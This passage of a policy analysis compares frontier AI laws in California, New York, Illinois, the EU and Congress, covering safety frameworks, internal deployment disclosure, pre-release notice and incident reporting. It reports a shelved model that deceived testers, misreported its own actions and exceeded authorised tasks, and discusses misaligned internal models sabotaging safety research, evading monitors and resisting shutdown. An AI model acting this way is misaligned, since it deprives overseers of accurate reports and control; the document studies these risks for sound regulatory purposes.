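One way to test such wording is to ask whether an investigator with all the company's records could ever prove a breach. With Anthropic's phrase, the investigator almost certainly couldn't, because a few emails to possible reviewers would count as working towards the practice. OpenAI's is somewhat better. "Sufficiently" leaves the judgment to OpenAI, but the safeguards have to exist before release, and an investigator could check that from dated records. Anthropic's policy also contains promises that an investigator could easily check, such as a risk report every three to six months and points at which senior officers and the board can veto a big advance in capability.

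Anthropic's scaling policy may not be the document that California can enforce, because the company wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, complained that this framework is weaker and "contains no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended it as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Even if Calvin is right, the framework might satisfy the tenth topic, which only requires a description.

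Defenders of the law can point out that it at least requires companies to say something about the hard topics. SB 53's ban on misleading statements also covers whatever a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, including in a voluntary policy, so a company takes a legal risk if it advertises a strict policy and ignores it. Legislators would also struggle to write better thresholds. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates since the previous report in February to the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Thresholds written into a statute in 2025 would probably have needed the same revisions.

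This defence works well for procedures but badly for levels of risk. A company can reasonably promise that a named officer will review certain tests before staff start using a model, and the state can enforce that promise. But the company still chooses how much danger is acceptable, and it may revise its threshold just as a model approaches it. Legislators could narrow the problem by requiring every framework to state who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, on what evidence and by when. Illinois may need a similar rule before its yearly audits begin, because an auditor cannot check compliance with a commitment that is too vague to break.

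### Why release is a poor trigger

SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer "deploys" a model, meaning it makes the model available to a third party for use. Use by the developer's own staff does not count, nor does giving an outside group access mainly for testing. A company can therefore use its most capable model in its own research for months without publishing anything about it.

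By Amodei's account, Anthropic already had models of the Mythos class in February 2026 but gave outside partners access only in April. In July its most capable model, which it called "Model 2", was slightly stronger overall than Mythos 5 and available only inside the company.

Internal models also do some of the most sensitive work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, April 2026) warns that a misaligned model (one whose aims differ from its developer's) could manipulate safety research, plant flaws in code or poison the training data of its successors. A customer's chatbot has far fewer chances to do any of that. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*.

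People who see only released models also get an outdated picture of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz reports that one estimate of the speedup in progress rose from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times because of recent internal models. The increase is modest, but it brings the estimate closer to the doubling that Anthropic uses as a threshold.

One fix would be to add a section on internal use to each system card. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that this would be convenient but prefer a separate periodic report, because a card would probably leave out research and testing unrelated to the model being released. METR reached a similar view after a pilot exercise on AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In a June 2026 progress report, it called periodic assessment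 of a whole company "much more promising" for misalignment risks than assessing one model at its public release. METR was writing for its supporters about its own method, so it had an interest in saying this, but the argument about timing still holds.

### Summaries for the state

California requires a large frontier developer to send Cal OES a private summary, every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. The developer may instead choose "another reasonable schedule" and tell Cal OES in writing. The statute does not define "reasonable", so a company could propose filing every six months and wait to see whether anyone objected.

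The statute also does not list what the summary must contain. It requires a summary of "any assessment", which on its own would require nothing from a company that had not made any. The duty to make assessments comes indirectly, from the tenth framework topic and the duty to follow the framework. If the framework is vague about internal use, the summaries can also lack detail. The public will not see them because the filings are confidential.

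New York's RAISE Act will require similar confidential quarterly summaries, and its frameworks must also cover internal use. Illinois follows the same model.

The EU does not require a separate filing on internal use. Under its code of practice, the model report for a systemic-risk model must describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". This is more specific than anything in SB 53. But the report is due when the developer puts the model on the market, so a model used only inside the company can again go unreported.

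### What a useful summary would contain

Charnock and colleagues wrote their proposal partly to fill in these blank summaries. It covers any model that does "privileged" work inside a company, such as AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models, even if the public can also use it. They sort the information into four categories.

| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Main benefit | Main risk |
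|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; scores on tests of AI research skill; their share of internal computing | Outsiders can notice jumps in ability and a shift towards automated research | Rivals learn the company's strategy and may speed up in response |
| Usage | Kinds of task; how long models work without human steering; share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews | Outsiders can judge how much damage an accident could do | Rivals learn about workflows; low levels of review attract criticism |
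| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other safeguards; attempts to defeat them; scores on misalignment tests | Experts can find weaknesses, and others gain some assurance | Attackers or a misaligned model learn what to evade |
| Governance | Banned uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behaviour; how often the company reviews its rules | Outsiders can see whether the company has planned for known dangers and who controls the models | Staff may avoid looking for problems they would have to disclose; companies may cite weaker rivals as an excuse |

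For most of these risks, the proposed remedy is to publish a general summary and give the detail to regulators or trusted evaluators. This is sensible for safeguards, where there is evidence that outside scrutiny helps. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. The remedy does less to prevent embarrassment because, as Charnock and colleagues admit, a confidential filing can still alarm the regulator that reads it, although alerting regulators to concerns is arguably the filing's purpose.

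They also pick four items to start with:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond
- broadly, how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models
- what safeguards apply to internal models
- what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how

The last item is probably the most useful to a state official. If a company reported that experts reviewed 90% of changes in one quarter and 40% in the next, an official without technical training could see the drop and ask why. A company could more easily answer the second item with adjectives instead of measurements, so an official should ask for test scores as well.

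Charnock and colleagues suggest a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of internal models changes significantly. They don't define "significantly" but mention one possible threshold, a change that invalidates the company's previous argument that the system is safe. When little has changed, the quarterly report could be short.

The proposal is weakest on verification. Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders would struggle to check the reports, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because a written record could later expose them. That seems optimistic, since the record deters a company only if it expects someone to check it against the facts, and very few outsiders can see the facts about an internal model.

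### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes more about internal use than SB 53 requires, so its August risk report is a good test of what publication can achieve. The report covers models as of 15 July 2026, including Model 2, and describes how the company reviews models before internal use and monitors them afterwards. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February, according to ITmedia's Japanese trade article *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*.

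Anthropic supports that rating by arguing that its models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it does not know about is very unlikely. It adds that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), read the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

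The reason for a low risk rating matters as much as the rating, and an official who recorded only the rating would miss it. If the risk is low because safeguards work, the rating may also hold for the next model. But a rating that is low because models are not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe becomes less reliable with each more capable model.

The public version also made Anthropic's monitoring look too strong. METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested because of examples that appeared only in the internal version. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since an example that exposes a weak monitor can also help someone evade it. But redacting for security reasons tends to remove bad news about security. SB 53 requires developers to describe and justify redactions in the documents it makes them publish. The note "examples withheld for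 security reasons" might well satisfy that rule, but readers wouldn't learn from it that the examples would have changed their minds.

Anthropic was blunter with investors. In its share-offering document of 26 October, six days after METR's review, it acknowledged that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports.

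Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report. It is therefore better evidence about the quality of Anthropic's argument than about the models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments.

METR had much more access for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two reviews addressed different questions, so the extra access may not explain the sharper criticism. The November review shows that a well-informed outsider can disagree with a company about whether it has crossed a threshold in its own policy. Hardly anyone else outside Anthropic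 could have known enough to disagree.

For that review, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Lawmakers could easily adopt a similar term by requiring a developer that redacts a risk report to state whether a reader of the full version would reach a less favourable conclusion. SB 53's ban on misleading statements would then apply to that statement.

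Expert criticism can also improve the reports. In a May 2026 review, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then updated its review, anticipating changes to the public text. Cal OES would need similar expertise, from its own staff or outsiders, to send a weak summary back with useful questions.

### A model that never comes out

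On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October for ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes reported its own actions inaccurately. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back and, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, used external tools when doing so was unsafe. The model was less "lazy" on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

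Suppose OpenAI never releases the model. It has not published the model's training compute, but training a flagship model of this kind very probably takes more than 10²⁶ operations, and OpenAI's revenue is far above $500 million. What would OpenAI have to report?

OpenAI would owe no transparency report in California if outsiders received the model only for testing. If even a few customers had a preview for their own work, that would count as deployment, and the report would have been due by then. Otherwise, shelving the model, which was probably the right decision, also removes the duty to publish the test results behind that decision.

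The framework would still apply, because SB 53 requires it to cover extensive internal use as well as release. OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards during development for any model with "Critical" capability, and OpenAI announced on 3 September that GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had reached that level in cybersecurity. If GPT-6.1 Astra reached it too, and OpenAI has kept the rule in its California framework, the company had to have safeguards in place while developing the model. It would not have to publish anything new unless it changed the framework.

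It is harder to say whether OpenAI would have to cover Astra in its internal-use summary. If its engineers kept working with the model and the company assessed the catastrophic risk, Cal OES should receive a summary with the next filing. If OpenAI only tested the model and then stored it unused, it could argue that this was not "internal use", a term SB 53 does not define. SB 53 also does not require the summary to name individual models, so Cal OES might not realise that a filing covered Astra.

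An incident report is also unlikely, because California's definition of an incident excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. New York and Illinois would have received nothing in September 2026 because their laws were not yet in force. From 2027, their rules would leave much the same gaps.

In Europe, OpenAI would probably have had to notify the Commission once it expected the model's training to exceed 10²⁵ operations, because it was planning to release the model at the time. It would never have to submit the model report under the code of practice. It is uncertain whether the AI Act's other duties apply to a model that stays off the market. The Act defines a provider partly as one that places a model on the market, but a recital says that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

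The public therefore learned about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI chose to talk about it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that OpenAI keeps a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. Those remarks don't specify what bar a model must meet before OpenAI's own staff can use it.

California could close most of this gap by requiring developers to list in each quarterly summary every frontier model they have finished training but not released, with its main safety results and whether anyone inside the company still uses it. A rule that covered only models shelved for safety reasons would encourage companies to test less or to claim that they shelved a model for commercial reasons. If the rule covered every unreleased model, OpenAI would have to include Astra, whatever reason it gave for holding it back.

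## Giving notice before training or release

Under a duty to give notice, an authority can learn of a model even if its developer later shelves it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Legislators can choose from five main versions of this duty, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Option | What the authority learns | What it can do next | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Which companies build frontier models, and whom to contact there | Ask questions; spot companies that have not registered | New York's disclosure statement |
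| Notice of a large training run | That a powerful model is coming, often months ahead | Plan tests, hire experts, request documents | EU notification |
| Publication at release | The developer's own account of the model | Read it when everyone else does; investigate afterwards | California's transparency report |
| Notice with a waiting period | That a release is coming, and the earliest date for it | Test the model, warn likely victims, object if the law allows it | US merger notification |
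| Approval | Whatever it needs for a decision | Refuse | Licensing of new medicines |

The ranking is rough. Notice of a training run arrives much earlier than a published report but contains far less.

A notice requirement lets a company release its model if the authority has not responded by the end of the notice period. If the company must keep waiting for approval, the law requires a licence, even if the statute uses another term. Some laws fall in between because they let officials forbid a release, but only before a deadline.

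### The rules in New York, the EU and California

From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with New York's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, the statement includes business names, office addresses, certain owners and contacts for government inquiries. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if its ownership or other material facts change.

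None of this information describes a model, and a company could file in January and train three new models before it had to file again. Officials can still use the filing to contact large developers and bill them for their share of the cost of running the new office. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. The public list of filers may well be a stronger incentive to file.

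The EU's duty applies to particular models and starts much earlier, once a provider knows that a model will cross the compute threshold. Article 52 of the AI Act requires notice "without delay" and within two weeks at most. The article does not specify the moment when the two weeks start, but the obvious one is when the company commits the computing power.

If the provider argues that its model poses no systemic risk, the European Commission can reject the argument. The Commission also publishes a list of the models it treats as posing systemic risk. It cannot make the provider delay release, but once officials know about a model, they can start asking for documents. The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a risk and ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

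SB 53 requires publication "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so Cal OES may get no warning. The June draft of the federal Great American AI Act used the same phrase, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Obernolte's office. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, required a report "before or when" a developer deploys a model, according to her office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Publication at release still records what the developer claimed that day, which matters if something later goes wrong.

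### The federal reporting order of 2023

The United States once came close to requiring notice of training runs. Under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, companies training or intending to train models above its threshold had to report to the Commerce Department on planned training, the security and ownership of model weights, and the results of adversarial tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation.

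In September 2024 the department proposed a standing rule. Each quarter, companies would report any such training that they were doing or planned to start within six months. The department would then send questions, which companies would have 30 days to answer. Officials expected the rule to apply to no more than 15 companies. It would not allow them to delay a training run or a release.

The department never finalised the rule. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the revoked order as defunct. Six months' warning is more than any American rule now provides.

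### The June 2026 executive order

*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that President Trump signed his own order on 2 June 2026, after postponing a nearly identical draft in late May. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber abilities. A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners".

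The 30 days therefore end when the first outside partners get the model. If only those partners have access for another month, officials will have seen the model two months before the public. But "up to" sets no minimum, so a single day's access would fit the wording. The tests also cover only cyber ability, so a model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer that declines to take part breaks no law, but *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) warns that it could be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts, federal cybersecurity resources or selection as a trusted partner.

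A White House official told Semafor that agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). The White House then decided to keep it private and share the details only with selected companies, according to Fortune's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Refusing that request entirely seems hard to justify. Officials have a good reason to hide test questions, but a small developer that was not briefed can't sensibly decide whether to join a process without reading its terms.

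### The blocked bill, the accord and the December proposals

On 29 September 2026, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have required developers to give the government 45 days' access to a model before release. The same day, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord.

Under the accord, quoted at length in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, each company commits to four things: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the process. None of these commitments requires a company to notify the government of a release or give it access to a model. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties and does not settle who picks the auditors or what standards they apply,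 as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. The accord is a poor substitute for the blocked bill because it addresses a different problem. An auditor who reports to a company's board may improve the company's safeguards without helping a power grid operator prepare for a new hacking tool.

The signatories did accept that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time. By early December the White House's SI Force had set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire external auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. ("SI" is the administration's new official term for AI.)

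Several bills in Congress would go further. They differ mainly in who examines the model and whether anyone can stop its release.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Examination before release | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure A.I. Development Act (Senator Mark Warner) | Introduced | NSA gets the model at least 21 days ahead | None; NSA offers guidance |
| American AI Security Act (Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler) | Introduced | NSA has 30 days, with a possible 30 more | Release generally depends on following NSA recommendations, but may go ahead if the review overruns |
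| FRONTIER Act, revised (Representative Lori Trahan) | New version published | Independent organisations test the model | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company test models before internal or external deployment | Yes |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Introduced | Independent organisations test the model | Yes; every covered release needs approval |

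Senator Warner's bill would require notice and a waiting period, but no formal license. Developers would have to register their models and hand over the weights and runtime details, and would face fines of at least $100,000 a day for failing to comply, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The NSA could only share guidance afterwards, an arrangement that King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* calls "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". Instead of using a compute threshold, the bill covers any model that performs, or that someone could modify to perform, at a high level on tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, according to the text from Senator Warner's office (2026). That definition would cover a small but dangerous model, but it would also leave a developer unsure whether it owes notice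 until someone has tested the model.

Gottheimer's bill is on the borderline between notice and licensing. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the developer generally has to follow the NSA's recommendations before release, but may release the model if the government misses its deadline. The NSA would therefore have something close to a veto, but only if it worked quickly.

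Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three newest proposals, partly because it covers models before a company uses them internally. Its main weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. They say MONITOR's approval rule would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, the voluntary framework has moved far from the order's disclaimer, but outsiders can hardly check because the framework is unpublished.

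Other proposals would also leave the decision to officials. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a plan to require AI companies to get a charter to operate and federal approval for each high-risk system. Democrats will take control of Congress in January with a 56–44 Senate majority, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes.

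### What testers can do in 30 or 45 days

A waiting period is justified only if someone uses it, for example to test the model. The best guide is the pre-release testing that the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have both done under voluntary agreements.

In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested the cyber, biological and software development skills of OpenAI's o1 model. It solved 45% of a set of 40 public hacking challenges, while the best earlier model they compared it with solved 35%. The institutes called the results preliminary because they had limited time and resources. In 2025 CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Both exercises suggest that a month is long enough to learn something useful.

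Testing safeguards is taking longer, though, because the safeguards are improving. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK institute compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general way around the first model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the second, roughly 42 times as long. Another increase of that size would bring the time to about 294 hours, or more than seven working weeks for one expert. A team could divide up some of that work, but a notice period fixed in statute may still become too short.

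Some tests take too long to fit within a waiting period. A trial that recruits novices and compares their laboratory work with and without a model's help takes months to arrange and run. Collecting a human baseline for a new test is also slow. Testers have to prepare these trials and baselines before they receive the model, which is an argument for combining a waiting period with the EU's early notice of training.

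Thirty days is probably enough for automated tests of the model's abilities and a serious attempt to break its safeguards, if the testers have their tools ready and receive the right version of the model. David Rein's three-week attack on Anthropic's internal monitoring would also have fit within that period. The extra 15 days in the blocked bill would mostly give the developer time to fix what the testers found and the testers time to check the fixes.

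### Four releases in seven weeks

Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, by the count of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The average number of reviews open at any time equals the rate at which models arrive multiplied by the length of each review, a result that queueing theorists call Little's law. For a 45-day review,

(4 models / 49 days) × 45 days ≈ 3.7 reviews open at once.

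With a 30-day review, one company would have about 2.4 reviews open at once, and with Warner's 21 days, about 1.7. If four other developers released models at the same pace, a 45-day rule would keep more than 18 reviews open across the five companies.

The example probably overstates the load, since few companies sustain such a pace all year and an authority could examine closely related models together. But small staff shortages add up quickly. An office with two teams, each spending 45 days on a model, would finish about 2.2 reviews in seven weeks while four new models arrived. After 28 weeks, it would have a backlog of about seven models from Google alone.

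If the government misses its deadline, that backlog will either let companies release models without a proper examination or delay their release, depending on whether the law treats silence as permission. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises the first problem with a framework under which CAISI must evaluate models but cannot block them, and developers may proceed if it runs late. It argues that such a check is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. Under the opposite rule, companies must wait because the government is short of staff. Charging developers for the office that supervises them, as New York does, would help under either rule.

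Waiting also means the public gets older models. In the autumn, Google had a new model ready about every 12 days. At that pace, it would have three newer models in the queue by the end of a 45-day review.

### What mergers and new chemicals suggest

Two American notice systems have run long enough to show how these choices work in practice. Since the 1970s, companies planning a large merger have had to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and wait, usually for 30 days. If officials want a closer look, they issue a "second request" for documents, and the wait continues until 30 days after the companies comply. If officials do nothing, the companies may complete the deal.

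The agencies' annual report for fiscal 2023 lists 1,805 reported transactions and 37 second requests, about 2%. The agencies took enforcement action against 28 mergers that year. They can handle this volume because officials let almost every deal through after a first look, during a short standard wait, and concentrate on a few. The longer wait applies only when officials have found a reason for it.

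The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires a manufacturer to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical. For 40 years, the company could start once the 90 days were up unless the EPA acted. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2005 that EPA reviews had led to some action to reduce risk for more than 3,500 of the 32,000 chemicals submitted, or about 11%.

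In 2016 Congress changed the law so that the EPA's silence no longer allows production of a new chemical to start. The agency must first make a finding on each one, which turned a notice requirement into something very close to licensing. The GAO later found that from 2017 to 2022 the EPA finished fewer than 10% of these reviews within 90 days. Critics of AI licensing could fairly cite this as a warning, although it is mostly a warning about giving an agency a much bigger job without enough staff.

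Neither comparison is exact. Unlike a chemical, a model may change every few weeks after its review. Courts struggle to undo a completed merger, but a company can withdraw a model within minutes if it runs on the company's own servers, though not if anyone can download the weights. A waiting period is therefore most valuable before an open-weight release, and a single 30- or 45-day rule would impose the same wait on every release.

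### Delay, leaks, updates and drift

Developers' most immediate objection is delay. When Anthropic postponed training its next model, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. A 45-day review is slightly longer. If every American developer waits equally, none loses ground to another, but foreign rivals might gain. Delay can also hurt the people a review is meant to protect, since hospitals and software companies want the strongest model to find their own weaknesses. The June order partly addresses this by giving trusted partners the model before everyone else. A developer could also let officials test during its own final checks, so that much of the 30 days adds no delay.

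Amodei proposed a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, before companies use a new model to help build its successors. A rule that applies only at release would not cover that use.

Leaks are more worrying when the government receives the weights, as it would under Warner's bill, because a thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Merger officials routinely handle secret business plans, and the law keeps the filings confidential, but a thief could use a stolen model to write malware, which isn't possible with a stolen merger filing. Testing on the developer's own servers avoids most of this danger, but it lets the developer watch the tests, so officials would need a way to keep their questions private.

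Frequent small updates make it hard to define which changes should trigger a review. A company will hesitate to fix faults if every change triggers one, but if only "substantial" changes count, it can split a large advance into small updates. Five updates that each improve a test score by 4% together raise it by almost 22% (1.04⁵ ≈ 1.217). Legislators can prevent this by requiring each update to be compared with the last version that officials reviewed, rather than with the most recent release.

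Finally, opponents fear that notice will lead to licensing. Levi and colleagues report that some commentators already see the June order as a step towards stricter rules, and the MONITOR Act followed six months later. The chemicals law did move from notice to licensing, but that took 40 years and another act of Congress. Merger review still allows a deal to close if officials don't act. People who favour licensing would not object to the shift. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Schiff argues that competition makes voluntary restraint "difficult to sustain" because a company that slows down for safety risks falling behind.

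The merger system is the better template for a legislature that wants advance warning without requiring a licence. A developer would give notice when it commits computing power to a training run, then file a short form before each release. Officials would clear most releases within a week and hold for 30 days only those that go well beyond the last model they reviewed. If one of Google's four autumn releases had needed the full 30 days and the other three a week each, an average of about one review would have been open at a time over 49 days ((30 + 3 × 7) / 49).

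## Reporting incidents

Even a thorough review before release will miss some dangers, because customers try things that testers never thought of. Incident reporting is meant to catch those. Handling an incident involves six steps: someone detects it, then the developer decides whether it is reportable, files a first report, updates that report, works out the cause and shares the lessons. Lawmakers have a choice at every step, and the EU and the American states have mostly chosen differently.

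### Detection

Under SB 53, the duty to report starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that looks less carefully for incidents will find fewer to report. The law requires large frontier developers to describe how they identify incidents, but it doesn't require anyone to monitor a model or keep logs.

The EU's code of practice is more demanding. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories promise to search police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and downstream companies how to report problems. They also agree to keep records before an incident occurs, because the evidence is often scattered and may no longer exist by the time a company learns of it.

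Legislators who don't want to prescribe monitoring could borrow a rule from American health-privacy law. The rule treats a hospital or insurer as having discovered a data breach on the first day it would have known about the breach with reasonable diligence. Under a similar rule, a developer couldn't avoid its reporting duties by failing to look for incidents.

Members of the public can also report incidents in California, and from January 2027 in New York and Illinois. Officials must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. That discretion is understandable for an office expecting many trivial complaints, but a doctor or a family may be the only people who can connect an injury to a model. Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argued in 2024 for a hybrid system that combines mandatory,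 voluntary and citizen reports.

### Classification

The California Legislature defined four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or removal, that results in death or bodily injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
4. a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke it

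Under SB 53, a developer would not have to tell California that a foreign intelligence service had copied a model's weights if nobody was hurt. Any injury would probably come months later, when it might be impossible to trace to the stolen copy. The law's whistleblower chapter defines "critical safety incident" more broadly than its reporting rules do, and also counts interference with weights that causes property loss. That definition helps determine which employees are protected, but it doesn't affect what the company must report.

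The statute's clause on catastrophic risk is unclear about how much harm must occur before an incident is reportable. On a narrow reading, such a risk materialises only when more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or damage exceeds $1 billion. An AI-run cyberattack that cost hospitals $400 million would not be reportable. On a broader reading, a biological attack that could have killed thousands but killed three would be reportable.

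Deception is the only incident on the list that doesn't require harm. But the model must deceive its own developer, so lying to a customer or an outside tester doesn't count. The developer is also the first to judge whether the episode shows a "materially increased" risk.

Summaries by DWT and Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), show that New York and Illinois use the same four definitions. According to Willkie Farr & Gallagher (2025), the first version of New York's law also covered incidents that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no harm had followed. The 2026 amendments removed that wording.

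The EU AI Act has a lower threshold for reporting and covers more kinds of harm. It defines a "serious incident" as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code of practice also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights. If a man killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot, a provider that reasonably suspected its model's involvement would have to report the death in the EU, but the case would not meet any of California's definitions.

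Providers have had little official help in applying the EU definition of a serious incident to general-purpose models. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents covers only high-risk AI systems, which fall under a separate reporting duty.

Two bills in Congress would cover more than the state laws. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It drops the injury condition for stolen weights and loss of control, so both would count as incidents even if no one is hurt. Three of its four kinds of incident therefore require no harm, as the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out.

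The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in June, is broader still. It covers attempts by a model to evade oversight, resist shutdown or obtain unauthorised access. It also covers some dangerous abilities, such as being able to materially help someone make a biological weapon, even if nobody has used them. The Commerce Department would decide which models and developers the bill covers.

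Moran's bill also has a narrower exemption for tests than California's law, which exempts deception in any test designed to provoke it. The bill would exempt test behaviour only if the model is not in production use and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would behave in production. If GPT-6.1 Astra had been a covered model under the bill, OpenAI might well have had to report the deception that was part of why it shelved the model.

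### The first report

California's reporting form must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) has the same list. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also includes all four items in its form, but its clause on what a developer must disclose omits internal use.

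None of these lists includes the model's name, the number of people hurt, the suspected cause or the developer's response. A company could probably comply in four sentences. The statutes set out what the form must include, which arguably leaves officials free to add other fields. The model's name and version would be good first additions.

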